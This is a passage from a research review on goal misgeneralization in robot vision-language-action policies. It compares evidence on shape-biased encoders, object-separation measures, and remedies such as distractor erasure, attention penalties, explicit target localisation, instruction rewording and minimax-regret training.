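The nine runs in which π0.5 tracked a displaced object show that it doesn't replay a fixed path. But a robot could do this without pursuing a goal, by reaching towards a remembered spot, steering to any object near its gripper and then closing the gripper. That simple rule would produce both the tracking and the grasp at nothing. Langosco and colleagues' test compares goals with this kind of fixed reaction, and the evidence so far gives little reason to favour a goal as the explanation.

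Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the robot could still do the intended task, whatever goes on inside it. π0.5 meets this condition at least some of the time, because blocking one route more than doubled its reaches to moved objects without any retraining. The case for π0 is much weaker, since the same intervention produced no such reaches. Paired-scene training shows that π0.5 can learn to handle more swaps, but Chen and colleagues trained their main models for 30,000 steps, which hardly counts as a little extra training. By this definition, the same wrong reach could be goal misgeneralization in π0.5 and a lost capability in π0.

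"Retrieval" seems to describe most of the LIBERO failures better than "goal" does, because it predicts more. If a robot is retrieving trained behavior, it should repeat trained tasks when given new requests, correct small displacements and fail at large ones. Calling the old place a goal adds little unless the robot will also find new ways to reach it.

Researchers could test that directly by blocking the usual path and leaving another open, starting the arm from many poses, or sliding the object out of its old place during the reach. An agent with a goal should keep pursuing the same target by new routes, while a robot that recalls a stored movement should lose the target once it leaves the familiar region. The answer may vary between objects even within one policy, as π0.5 can locate a moved pack of butter but apparently not the barbecue sauce.

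## Whether making encoders rely on shape helps robots

There is little evidence that a high shape bias in the encoder makes a robot more reliable. Making encoders rely more on shape is an obvious remedy if surface appearance misleads them, and several methods raise shape bias, some of them greatly. But there is also little evidence that these methods make encoders better at recognising whole objects.

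### Raising shape bias

The best-known way to make an encoder rely on shape is to train it on Stylized ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper on cue conflict. They used style transfer to repaint ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Texture then no longer predicted the label, so a network had to use other cues. This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%.

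Adversarial training also raises shape bias, as do training on noisy pictures and a design that passes on only the most active units in each layer. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which noisy training pictures gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 78%.

Wolff and colleagues then got the same effect without further training by blurring each picture before feeding it to an already trained network. Blurring is a low-pass filter, which removes high spatial frequencies (fine detail) and keeps the broad pattern. With blurred pictures, a ResNet-101 with ordinary training reached a shape bias of 80%.

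The main experiment used a large CLIP model and 17 sets of altered pictures that people had also classified. The table includes the previous record holder for agreement with people, Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures.

| Observer | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on altered pictures (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 72 | 0.43 |
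| CLIP | 60 | 78 | 0.28 |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 91 | 75 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, pictures blurred | 96 | 72 | 0.37 |
| Imagen | 99 | 71 | 0.31 |

Some researchers had credited Imagen's human-like errors to its training as a generator. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, and the third row shows that shrinking alone can have such an effect.

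Blurring also raised agreement with people more than training on blurred pictures had. In the earlier work that Wolff and colleagues cite, networks trained on blurred pictures agreed with people slightly more than standard networks did, but their error consistency stayed well below 0.2.

The blur didn't change CLIP's weights, so CLIP can't have learned anything new about shapes. The blur removed the texture that had been competing with shape. Part of the gain in error consistency may also come from CLIP's accuracy falling to exactly the human level, which raised the measure's maximum.

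The match with people also applies only to brief glimpses. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and the best blur roughly reproduces the eye's sensitivity to detail at that duration. Wolff and colleagues did not test any robots, which have longer to look and probably need sharp edges to close their grippers in the right place. Blur and other image noise lowered success in *LIBERO-Plus*, although those policies had not trained on blurred images.

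### Two animals from the same pieces

A network's shape bias can rise just because the network has become worse at using texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that directly measures a network's use of whole-object shape.

Each test item is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator makes both pictures at once, starting from random noise and removing a little at each step. At every step, it computes one change that would make the current picture more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture more like an elephant. It then moves the pieces of the second change back to their places in the first arrangement and adds the two changes together.

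The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly, and the result is called the configural shape score. Random guessing would give about 1%.

Networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs scored very differently. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures scored 24%, while a SigLIP model of the same size, with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy, scored 78%. ResNet-50 scored 17%, and one version of DINOv2 scored 61%. The best models came close to people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds.

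Stylized training, adversarial training, and letting only a network's most active units pass on their signals all greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the configural score.

Stylized training can raise a network's shape bias even if the network has learned nothing new about shapes. As a simplified example, suppose a network classifies a picture of a cat with elephant skin. It gives "cat" 2 points for the outline of an ear and "elephant" 3 points for the skin, so it outputs "elephant". If stylized training then halves the weight of texture, "elephant" drops to 1.5 points while "cat" stays at 2, so the network outputs "cat".

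The same network can also be tested on an anagram, a pair of pictures that arrange the same ears and patches of fur into different animals. If the network only adds up evidence from separate pieces, it gives both pictures the same answer whatever its weights are, so at least one answer is wrong. To name both animals correctly, it has to use how the pieces fit together.

If these networks had represented arrangement well but texture had overridden it, stylized training should have improved their performance on the anagrams. It did not, which suggests that they had little information about arrangement to begin with. This fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. Doshi and colleagues also found that the parts of a picture that most influenced a ResNet-50 after stylized training were often small, richly textured fragments.

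Doshi and colleagues also tested cue-conflict images with the texture only inside the object's outline, and shape bias rose across the 86 networks. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the one stylized training produces on the usual images. This supports Burgert and colleagues' objection to the textured backgrounds.

The anagram test covers only animals, all in one painted style, and is small enough that a single pair changes the score by 1.4 percentage points. Networks might also have used accidental features at the seams between pieces. That seems unlikely, because networks limited to small windows could detect such features but scored at most 5.5%.

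Shape bias and the configural score had a correlation of 0.64 across the 86 networks, but the configural score better predicted other abilities. Its correlation with reliance on the object rather than the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

Using an encoder with a high configural score does not guarantee a reliable robot. OpenVLA's two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, come from high-scoring families, yet the policy almost always failed under new lighting. However, robot training may have damaged their ability to represent shape.

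### Fifteen encoders on ten robot tasks

In *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) made the first broad comparison of shape bias with robot performance. They froze 15 pretrained encoders so that robot training could not change them. On top of each encoder, they trained small policies for ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave, turning a knob and hammering a nail. Each policy learned from ten demonstrations.

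The researchers trained 60 policies for each encoder, using three random seeds and two camera angles per task. They tested every policy in ten altered settings, with new lighting, new textures or one to nine added objects, for a total of 9,000 evaluations across all encoders.

Encoders designed for robots did not do especially well, and the best of them ranked seventh under altered conditions. One, trained on videos of people handling objects, succeeded 40% of the time in ordinary scenes but 7% of the time in altered ones.

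Burns and colleagues then looked for a property that would predict which encoders performed well in altered scenes. A higher shape bias went with better performance among ResNets, but it barely predicted performance among vision transformers.

The result for ResNets is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only three encoders. The researchers could measure shape bias only for encoders that already had a published ImageNet classifier. Three points can easily fall near a line by chance. The comparison among transformers included seven encoders.

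What did predict success among transformers was how well the encoder separated objects from their background. A transformer's attention weights form a map of the picture, and in some encoders this map roughly traces the objects, although nobody trained the encoder to find outlines. Burns and colleagues compared the maps from each encoder's last layer with hand-drawn outlines in ordinary photographs, using the Jaccard index:

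J = area in both the map and the outline / area in either

If the map and the object each cover 100 pixels and share 50, J is 50/150, or one third. A perfect match gives 1.

Encoders with a higher index did better in altered scenes. Those with the highest index also kept the highest success rates as distractor objects were added, even though one might expect an encoder that picks out objects to pick out distractors too.

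The researchers also tested two encoders on a real arm that had to pick up a screwdriver after the screwdriver had moved and the light had changed direction. The arm succeeded in four of ten trials with MoCo-v3, which separates objects well, and in none with MVP, where it failed to locate the screwdriver. With MoCo-v3, it located the screwdriver reliably but often failed to grip it. The test compared only one pair of encoders, and they differ in much more than object separation.

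### How stylized training can help when shape bias predicts little

One of the transformers, trained on Stylized ImageNet, did well in altered scenes. At first, this seems to contradict the finding that shape bias hardly matters for transformers.

But stylized training can help robots even if shape bias, the property it changes, is a poor predictor of their success. Suppose the training adds 10 percentage points to a robot's success rate with any encoder, but encoders differ by up to 40 points for other reasons, such as their design or the size of their training set. Shape bias would then predict little in a mixed group of encoders.

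Stylized training may also help for a reason unrelated to shape. It shows the encoder objects with many colours and surfaces, so the encoder's output may change less when somebody repaints a table. Burns and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation, concluding that the random changes made to training pictures matter more than whether the pictures have labels. Two of the stronger encoders, MoCo-v3 and DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), had trained on pictures with altered colours, blur and greyscale. The DINO recipe gave a strong shape bias to ResNet-50 but not to the equivalent transformer, which was the more robust of the two.

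Variety in the training pictures can't be the whole explanation either, since DINOv2 trained on highly varied pictures and did worse than DINO. The evidence for stylized training also comes from a single encoder. The ordinary transformer in the study had learned partly by imitating a larger network, while the stylized one had not, so the difference between them may not be due to stylized training alone.

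### Later tests of object separation

Later studies mostly support the idea that a robot does better when its encoder focuses on the relevant objects, but they give less support for the Jaccard index as a general predictor.

*Attentive Feature Aggregation* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 frozen encoders on ten simulated tasks with new lighting and table textures. Among transformers, success in the altered scenes correlated at 0.81 with the share of attention that fell on the robot and the task's objects. The robot did worse when the encoder spread its attention more widely (a correlation of −0.87).

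They then kept the encoders unchanged and altered how the policy uses their output. The usual method gives the policy one summary of the whole picture. They instead trained a small module to weight each part of the picture, so that the policy could learn which parts matter. On a real robot arm with up to seven distractors on the table, this raised success from 17.5% to 75%. Without distractors, the two versions scored 87.5% and 85%. Both used the same encoder, so it must already have supplied enough information about the target, which the ordinary policy used badly, and making the encoder rely more on shape would not have addressed the problem.

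Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Robots Pre-train Robots*, found an even higher correlation, 0.93, between success and how closely an encoder's focus matched the gripper and the task's objects. But they compared only a handful of encoders and measured success in ordinary scenes.

In the most direct follow-up, *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026), Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues tested nine encoders in three simulators and compared several possible predictors of success, including shape bias, ImageNet accuracy and the ability to segment a scene into objects. Segmentation predicted success well in RoboCasa but much less well in the other two simulators.

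A different measure predicted robots' success better than all of these. The researchers trained a simple layer on each encoder's output to recover facts that are available exactly in the simulator, such as each object's position, orientation, size and material, the lighting, and the angles of the robot's joints. The more accurately the layer recovered these facts, the more often robots using that encoder succeeded. This makes sense because a robot needs information about where a mug is and which way its handle points, and shape bias doesn't measure whether an encoder provides either.

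The evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) trained agents to drive a simulated car and pick up objects. ImageNet accuracy predicted performance in altered scenes slightly better than segmentation did, whereas Burns and colleagues had found it a poor predictor for transformers. But Jones and colleagues used only CLIP and DINOv2, with varying amounts of further training, so their correlations are weak evidence about encoders in general.

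### Building object separation into the encoder

Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, tested whether object separation causes robustness, which correlations can't show, by adding it to an existing encoder. They put a layer on top of a frozen DINOv2, with ten vectors called slots that compete for parts of the picture. Ideally, one slot describes the gripper, another the target, and so on. The policy receives these ten slots instead of 196 patches.

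The table gives success rates in percent. In the last row, the slot layer learned from videos of robots instead of everyday photographs.

| Encoder | Simulation, new textures | Simulation, new lighting | Simulation, distractors | Real arm, new textures | Real arm, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 27 | 52 | 39 | 8 | 6 |
| DINOv2 with slots | 48 | 71 | 21 | 29 | 27 |
| DINOv2 with slots from robot videos | 36 | 65 | 46 | 44 | 37 |

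Slots clearly helped with new textures and lighting. But in simulation with distractors, the version trained on everyday photographs did much worse than plain DINOv2. Chapin and colleagues found that slots merge in crowded scenes, so one slot may describe both the target and an object beside it. For the version trained on robot videos, using 20 slots instead of ten raised success among distractors from 46% to 60% but lowered it in ordinary scenes from 76% to about 61%. The extra slots may have split single objects into parts, making the task harder for the policy.

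*SegDAC* (2025) reports a similar benefit in reinforcement learning. Its agent receives a separate token for each segment of the scene, and it scored 88% higher than the best competing method under the hardest changes of colour and texture.

A policy trained to predict where objects begin and end can still be affected by their colour. The policy in *Mask World Model* (2026) learns to predict masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. On a real robot, it succeeded in 56.3% of trials with new lighting and in 42.5% when the objects had new colours but the same shape and size.

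Coping with new surfaces and with extra objects seem to be partly separate abilities. In *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), a two-armed robot trained with part of the visual information missing. Its success rate rose from 1% to 78% on a blue tabletop and from 10% to 73% in low light. With distractors, it rose only from 49% to 56%, although the robot succeeded in 86% of trials without them. Success improved least in the distractor test, where the robot is most likely to go for a wrong object.

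### A teacher that knows only shape

Bernardy, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Policy Encoders with a Shape Teacher*, put shape into the encoder during robot training. Their teacher is a separate network, Point-MAE, that describes objects as clouds of points in three dimensions and receives no colour or texture. During training, the robot's encoder has to produce image features from which a small extra network can predict the teacher's description of the same part of the object. The total penalty is

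L = L_bc + λL_align

where L_bc is the ordinary imitation penalty, L_align measures how far the encoder's features are from the teacher's, and λ sets the balance between them. The robot needs neither the teacher nor a depth camera once training is over.

To find out what the encoder had learned, the researchers took small patches of objects in LIBERO scenes and, for each one, looked for the patch elsewhere that the encoder represented most similarly. The table gives the percentage of each kind of match.

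| Most similar patch | Pretrained policy | Pretrained, with shape teacher | From scratch | From scratch, with shape teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same object | 10.2 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 1.3 |
| On another object of similar shape | 8.2 | 35.1 | 10.7 | 36.4 |
| Somewhere unrelated | 81.6 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 62.2 |

The encoder did learn about shape, and after training with the teacher it matched the neck of one bottle to the neck of another. But in the first row, for the policy trained from scratch, matches on the same object almost disappeared. This could be a problem in LIBERO's object scenes, where several of the groceries have similar shapes. A robot told to fetch the salad dressing from among other bottles has to tell them apart by label and colour, and an encoder that treats all bottles alike could make a wrong choice more likely. However, when the researchers averaged each object's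 patches, the objects formed clearer groups with the teacher than without it.

Policies pretrained with the teacher reached the ordinary policy's success rate 4.7 times faster on the object tasks and 5.6 times faster on the spatial ones. The researchers also tried a different teacher, DINOv2, which encodes more about what objects are and less about their geometry.

| Tasks and starting point | Success after 100 rounds: no teacher, shape teacher, DINOv2 (%) | Speed-up: shape teacher, DINOv2 |
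|---|---|---|
| Object, pretrained | 85, 90, 91 | 4.7, 8.6 |
| Object, from scratch | 10, 53, 75 | 2.3, at least 11.1 |
| Spatial, pretrained | 71, 82, 85 | 5.6, 8.9 |
| Spatial, from scratch | 20, 62, 35 | 3.9, 3.7 |

DINOv2 was the better teacher in three of the four cases, but in two of those the difference was very small. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having any good teacher. Faster learning on LIBERO is weak evidence that a policy uses shape to find objects, because a policy can do well there by memorising places.

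The gains in robustness were uneven. When the researchers moved the target, the shape teacher reduced the drop in success more on the object tasks than on the spatial tasks. When they partly hid the target, the teacher helped on the spatial tasks but not on the object tasks. They did not test new textures, colours or lighting, where knowledge of shape should help most.

### Success rates and the choice of object

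These robot experiments measure whether the robot completed its task, not which object it approached, so the gains may reflect better aim or a firmer grip instead of better choices. Many of the simulated tasks have only one object to handle, so a wrong choice is hardly possible. The screwdriver trials come closest to measuring object choice, but the researchers only describe where the arm went wrong and don't report that it approached anything else.

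Researchers already have ways to measure which object a robot approaches, and scenes suitable for testing whether shape bias affects that choice. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) adds distractors that share the target's category, colour, shape or use. Researchers could run the same policy in these scenes with an encoder before and after training that raises its shape bias, and record which object the gripper reaches first. If shape bias affects the choice of object, the robot should approach distractors of the target's colour less often, and perhaps those of its shape more often.

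## Ways to keep a policy on the intended object

A remedy works only if it addresses the reason the arm chose the wrong object. Training on paired scenes makes the policy rely less on a memorised location, while training encoders to rely on shape has shown little clear benefit for choosing the right object. Other methods remove the competing object, specify the target more explicitly, or change the situations in which the agent learns its goal.

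### Removing the distraction

In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) edit the camera image and leave the policy unchanged. GPT-4o looks at the first image and lists everything irrelevant to the task, and a segmentation model finds the corresponding pixels. The software then blurs each irrelevant object, or adds noise to each irrelevant background region, and measures how much this shifts the policy's predicted movements:

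Δ(r) = average of ‖a − ã‖

Here a is the predicted change in the gripper's position with the original image, and ã is the prediction after region r has changed. The average covers the predicted steps and repeated samples. If Δ reaches 2 mm for an object, the software paints the object out. If Δ reaches 1 mm for a background region, the software recolours the region until the policy stops reacting to it. In one scene, the software erased a towel, an orange and a doughnut but left a knife and a cup.

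Adding five irrelevant objects to a task with a carrot and a plate lowered the success of Octo, a small VLA, by 40%. Selectively erasing objects from the image restored its success to 67%, the rate it had reached without the added objects. Erasing every irrelevant object did not, probably because Octo's training scenes included clutter and the painted-out patches looked unnatural. On a task where OpenVLA had to put an aubergine in a pot, both selective and complete erasure raised its success by 20–25%, but neither restored the perfect score it had without distractions. GPT-4o often overlooked the pot lids when identifying irrelevant objects.

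These trials are a poor test of object choice because the gripper started above the target and the target's position varied by only 1–3 cm. Octo usually failed by closing the gripper too early or missing, and OpenVLA usually failed by holding the aubergine without lifting it. Clutter can evidently disrupt the robot's movement even when the target is easy to choose.

Erasing a competing object should also prevent some wrong choices, whatever feature attracts the policy. In the earlier illustration, the colour-seeking policy still picked up the blue mug when nothing red was nearby. But the software can't erase an object the task needs, as in "put the mug in the red bowl". Erasing objects also wouldn't stop a policy from reaching for a remembered spot.

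*StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026) instead has the robot remove some of the objects from the table. The policy first attempts its task about ten times among various objects, and each run is labeled a success or failure. A vision-language model groups the runs by which objects were present and keeps the sets of objects with the highest success rate. In a new scene, it picks the largest of these sets whose objects are all present. A scripted controller then puts everything else in a bin.

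Suppose the policy succeeded in nine of ten runs without extra objects, nine of ten with a sponge, and three of ten with a sponge and an orange. If the table now holds a sponge, an orange and a banana, the robot removes the orange and the banana. It removes the banana because no earlier run showed that the banana was harmless.

On three real tasks with one to five distractors, this method raised the success rates of π0.5 and SmolVLA by an average of 40 percentage points but added about 200 seconds to each run. In a simulated scene with three distractors, a SmolVLA policy trained on 50 demonstrations improved from 0% to 66% with about three removals per run. One trained on 250 demonstrations improved by 13 points to 98% with about one removal per run. The method therefore intervenes less when the policy already handles clutter well.

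Choosing which distractors to remove can also go wrong. When Pangaonkar and colleagues dropped the set-based procedure and asked the model to remove as few distractors as necessary, it removed a cup the task needed in 12 of 25 episodes. The reported gains are in overall success, and part of them may come from a clearer path, since some of the added objects physically obstructed the robot.

### Training the policy to look at the target

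Demonstrations contain a clue about which object matters, because the target usually stays still until the gripper touches it. *A3-VLA* (2026) uses this clue to guide a policy's attention during training. Software marks image patches that change little before contact and a lot afterwards, and a segmentation model tracks the marked region through the recording. Nobody has to label the target by hand. Training then adds a penalty when the instruction's words direct too little attention to that region:

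penalty = max(0, 0.25 − m)²

where m is the share of attention on the target. If m is 0.10, the penalty is 0.0225. Above 0.25 there is no penalty, which leaves the policy free to use the rest of the picture. Two other penalties link the robot's state to its own image and make the target's vectors resemble the instruction's.

On VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes choosing among similar playing cards and mahjong tiles, average success rose from 47% to 64% for π0, from 41% to 67% for π0.5 and from 16% to 40% for OpenVLA-OFT.

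A task on a real robot gives better evidence about object choice. When the arm had to pick up a specified bottle, π0 succeeded in 5 of 20 trials with ordinary training and 15 of 20 with the attention penalties. The researchers gave half a point when a run failed partway and none when it was inconsistent with the instruction. The average scores imply that π0 acted against the instruction in 13 trials with ordinary training and three with the penalties. Reaching for the wrong bottle is the most likely explanation, though the scores don't show which object the robot reached for.

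The results under visual changes are less encouraging. The table gives average success on VLABench in percent.

| Policy | Ordinary scenes | New textures | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41 | 18 | 33 |
| π0.5 with attention penalties | 67 | 42 | 57 |

The retrained policy did better on every measure, but new textures still lowered its success by 25 points, compared with 23 for the ordinary policy, though it kept a larger fraction of its original success. The penalties seem to have improved the policy's performance on these tasks in general, with much less effect on its sensitivity to surfaces.

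They also can't determine which feature guides the attention, so a policy could satisfy them by attending to the target's usual colour or place. *A3-VLA* notes that the marked regions become less reliable when the target is very small, hidden or moving with a distractor.

### Locating the target before the arm moves

A more explicit approach is to give the policy the target's location as a separate input. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this in a policy called w²VLA. Each command has a skill, such as "rotate 90°", and an object, such as "banana". A frozen vision-language encoder compares the object's name with every patch of the image:

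m = softmax(V · e / 0.05)

V contains the patch vectors and e is the vector for the name. The softmax function turns the similarities into a heat map whose values sum to 1. Dividing the similarities by 0.05 sharpens the map, so a patch whose similarity is 0.1 higher gets about 7.4 times the weight. The policy uses the heat map first and the skill second. It also receives ordinary image features, but training hides them half the time so that the object's appearance can't determine the movement.

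The researchers trained policies on a small real arm with two objects at a time, each paired with its own skill, using 16 demonstrations per pair. They then swapped the skills, for example asking the robot to rotate a banana that it had only moved backwards in training. Each trial earned one point for interacting with the right object, one for the right skill and one for completing the task. On the swapped pairs, w²VLA scored 91.7%, π0.5 38.2% and OTTER, another VLA, 30.6%.

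All three policies generally went to the right object. π0.5 and OTTER then usually repeated the skill they had learned with that object, which earns about a third of the points. The improvement therefore came mainly from performing the right skill on the object. When Tsagkas and colleagues added three to five distractors, w²VLA's score for interacting with the target fell from 100% to 66.7%, but they attribute the failures to imprecise movements, such as grasping in mid-air, rather than to choosing the wrong object.

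In w²VLA's test on the altered scenes of *LIBERO-Plus*, the simulator supplied the target's location. The policy's own heat map had failed on several LIBERO objects that don't look like their names, such as a "cream cheese" that is a plain blue box. With the location supplied, w²VLA succeeded in 88.6% of ordinary runs, 87.0% with new lighting and 87.5% with new backgrounds. These small losses show that the rest of the policy tolerates these changes, but not that the encoder can still find the target. π0.5 had to find objects with its own vision and still scored 96.1% with new lighting and 95.2% with new backgrounds.

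When the camera moved, w²VLA's success rate fell to 9.8%, compared with 72.0% for π0.5, even though the simulator still marked the right object for w²VLA. The heat map gives a position in the image, and the policy had learned from one viewpoint how image positions correspond to places on the table. From another viewpoint, that correspondence sends the arm to the wrong place. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using depth and the camera's known position to express the target's location in three dimensions.

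*Agentic Scene Policies* (Morin, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses three-dimensional locations and no learned movement policy. The system segments the scene and stores each object as a cloud of points. Given the instruction "pick up the cup on the left", a Gemini model retrieves the objects most similar to "cup", checks which are cups and compares their positions. It then passes the chosen cup's identifier to a motion planner, which works out how to grasp the cup. Unlike a standard VLA, this system records its target before the arm moves, so a person or another program could check that target.

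The researchers tried 15 requests on a real tabletop, ten times each, without training any system on those tasks. Their system outperformed π0-FAST and π0.5 on 13 requests, and the two VLAs succeeded in about 20% of trials overall. Choosing the right object explains only part of the lead, because the VLAs most often failed at using the gripper, for instance by hovering over the correct object. They also struggled with "left", "right", "large" and "small", and a toy carrot often distracted π0-FAST.

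An explicit target can still be wrong. Morin and colleagues attribute 31 failures of their own system to perception. When a keyboard was upside down, for example, Gemini tended to locate the space bar where it would normally be. Evidently, general vision-language models can also rely on where an object usually is. The scripted skills also limit the system, since they cover grasping, pushing and pulling but not motions such as folding a shirt.

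### Rewording the instruction

If a policy has a weak link between an object's name and its appearance, a description may work better than the name. In *VLA Grounder*, Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) train a language model to rewrite instructions for a policy whose weights never change. The model sees the scene and proposes several commands, and the robot tries each one in simulation. Each command then gets a score relative to the others:

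advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

where R is the reward from that run. If one of four commands succeeds with a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the successful command has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes commands like the successful one more likely.

Rewording the instruction raised OpenVLA's average success from 24.4% to 63.9% and π0's from 18.3% to 40.0% on the earlier test in which a robot places a carrot on a named board. Success rose much less in scenes with several plates or several objects to carry, from 57.0% to 64.0% for OpenVLA and from 20.6% to 26.8% for π0. Rewording can't help much when the instruction is already clear or the movement is difficult.

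The researchers also tested object choice directly on a real robot arm. Each scene contained three objects, and a trial succeeded if the gripper reached the area above the requested object. The policy was MolmoAct2, which the rewriting model had never trained with.

| Requested object | Successes in ten trials, original wording | Successes in ten trials, reworded | New description |
|---|---|---|---|
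| Cucumber | 6 | 9 | Green cucumber |
| Charger | 4 | 8 | White cylinder |
| Toy baguette | 5 | 7 | Brown round object |
| Tape | 8 | 8 | Black circle |
| Toy building block | 3 | 6 | Brown cylinder |

The total rose from 26 to 38 out of 50. Ten trials are too few to compare individual instructions, but the overall improvement is unlikely to be chance. The robot didn't have to grasp anything, so a better grip can't explain the improvement.

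Rewording seems to work largely by giving the policy a colour to look for. Of 6,416 rewritten commands from the simulated scenes with several objects, 85% mentioned a colour and 19% a shape. This fits Kachaev and colleagues' earlier finding that OpenVLA still handled colour well after robot training. Rewording uses the policy's reliance on colour without reducing it, so a coloured lamp or a second green object could make "the green cucumber" a less useful description.

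A rewritten command can also name the wrong object. An automatic check found that 98.9% of the rewritten commands kept the original object and destination, but the researchers had trained the rewriter from the same model that did the checking, so the two may share mistakes. Training the rewriter for π0 took 76,800 simulated runs.

### Training where the wrong goal costs most

None of these methods changes a goal that the agent learned from the wrong feature. To do that, training has to include situations in which the wrong goal earns less reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for such situations by measuring regret:

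regret = best possible reward on a level − the agent's reward on that level

Minimax-regret training tries to minimise the agent's worst-case regret, whereas ordinary training maximises average reward. While the agent learns, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and has it train on them more often. If a simulated mouse has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, its regret is high whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects those levels.

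If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy earns the best possible reward on every level and so has zero regret. If training with this method gets within ε of that ideal, regret is guaranteed to be at most ε on any level the adversary could choose. The same limit applies to any mix of those levels, including the ones the agent meets after training.

In the earlier numerical example, ordinary training could stop at a policy that lost more than 0.72 after the shift. With the same tolerance of 0.01, successful minimax-regret training allows a loss of at most 0.01. The limit is looser for an agent that can't observe everything, such as a robot that relies on cameras, because even the best policy may have some regret.

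Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. The game most like choosing between objects contains cheese and a dish, which share a square in most training levels but not in the test. With ordinary training, the agents learned to seek the cheese once about 1% of training levels separated the two. The equivalent figure was about 10% in the other games, one with cheese in a corner and one with keys and chests.

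The strongest adversary kept agents from pursuing the wrong goal in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished that goal from the intended one. This adversary could edit levels and was given the best possible reward on each one, which the researchers calculated with a separate algorithm. In a robot's simulator, that reward would usually be unknown.

A more practical adversary estimates the best possible reward on each level from the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. In the game with keys and chests, the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance on the levels that mattered, so the adversary underestimated its regret there. Training with the level-editing adversary then worked less well than ordinary training. When no training level separated the goals, the method worked only if the adversary could create levels that did by editing existing ones.

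To use this method on a robot that seeks red objects, developers would need a simulator that can produce blue mugs beside red bowls and a reward that remains correct in those scenes. They wouldn't need to know beforehand that colour was the problem, as they would if they chose paired scenes by hand. But the agents in these experiments saw symbolic grids in which cheese and dishes have separate codes. The results show that the method can correct a goal, but not whether it would work when the agent might also misread the object.

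### Asking a mentor

Developers sometimes can't create the situations that would show which object a robot pursues before it is in use. For these cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert for the best action, incurring a penalty for doing so. Such an agent could avoid a wrong choice even if nobody predicted the change, provided it asks at the right time.

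Having an agent ask for help when it is unsure is least likely to work when the agent has learned the wrong goal, because it may be confident in the wrong object. Suppose an agent asks for help whenever its preferred choice has a probability below 80%. After training on red mugs, it encounters a blue mug and a red bowl. If it learned to seek redness, it might give the bowl a probability of 95% and pick it up without asking. If it learned to value redness and mug shape equally, it might be split between the two objects and ask for help.

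Measuring how unfamiliar the image looks would avoid this problem, because a blue mug looks unfamiliar whatever the agent's goal is. But so does a new lamp or tablecloth, so the agent might constantly ask about changes that don't matter. A higher threshold for asking would save the mentor's time but miss more of the changes that matter.

Developers could also train several agents and ask for help when they disagree. Experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest this would work only some of the time. Their agents disagreed over whether to pursue a green line or a yellow gem, which would have triggered a request. But most of them chose the yellow gem over a red line, so a majority vote would have approved the wrong object if the designer wanted lines.

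### What each method needs to know in advance

None of these methods requires developers to identify the misleading feature beforehand, but most require them to anticipate something about the new conditions. The image-editing method requires the least anticipation because it examines each scene as it arises. Minimax-regret training requires a way to generate the relevant changes, though developers don't need to know which ones will matter.

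Researchers have also tested some of these methods more directly than others on which object the policy chooses. The clearest test of a preference for surface appearance would be to give the target a new surface and a competing object the target's old one, but none of the robot experiments did this.

| Source | What developers need beforehand | Evidence about object choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | A model that recognises irrelevant objects, and trial runs to set the threshold | Overall success only |
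| Pangaonkar and colleagues | About ten labelled runs with likely distractors | Overall success only |
| *A3-VLA* | Demonstrations with a clear moment of contact | Indirect, from runs that went against the instruction |
| Tsagkas and colleagues | A fixed camera and objects that look like their names | A separate score for the right object, on a real arm |
| Morin and colleagues | A depth camera and scripted skills | Mostly success, with failures sorted by a person |
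| Shodiev and colleagues | Thousands of simulated runs with automatic rewards | Direct, from 50 real trials per condition |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Levels that separate the goals, and a correct reward on them | Reward for reaching cheese instead of a dish, in symbolic mazes |
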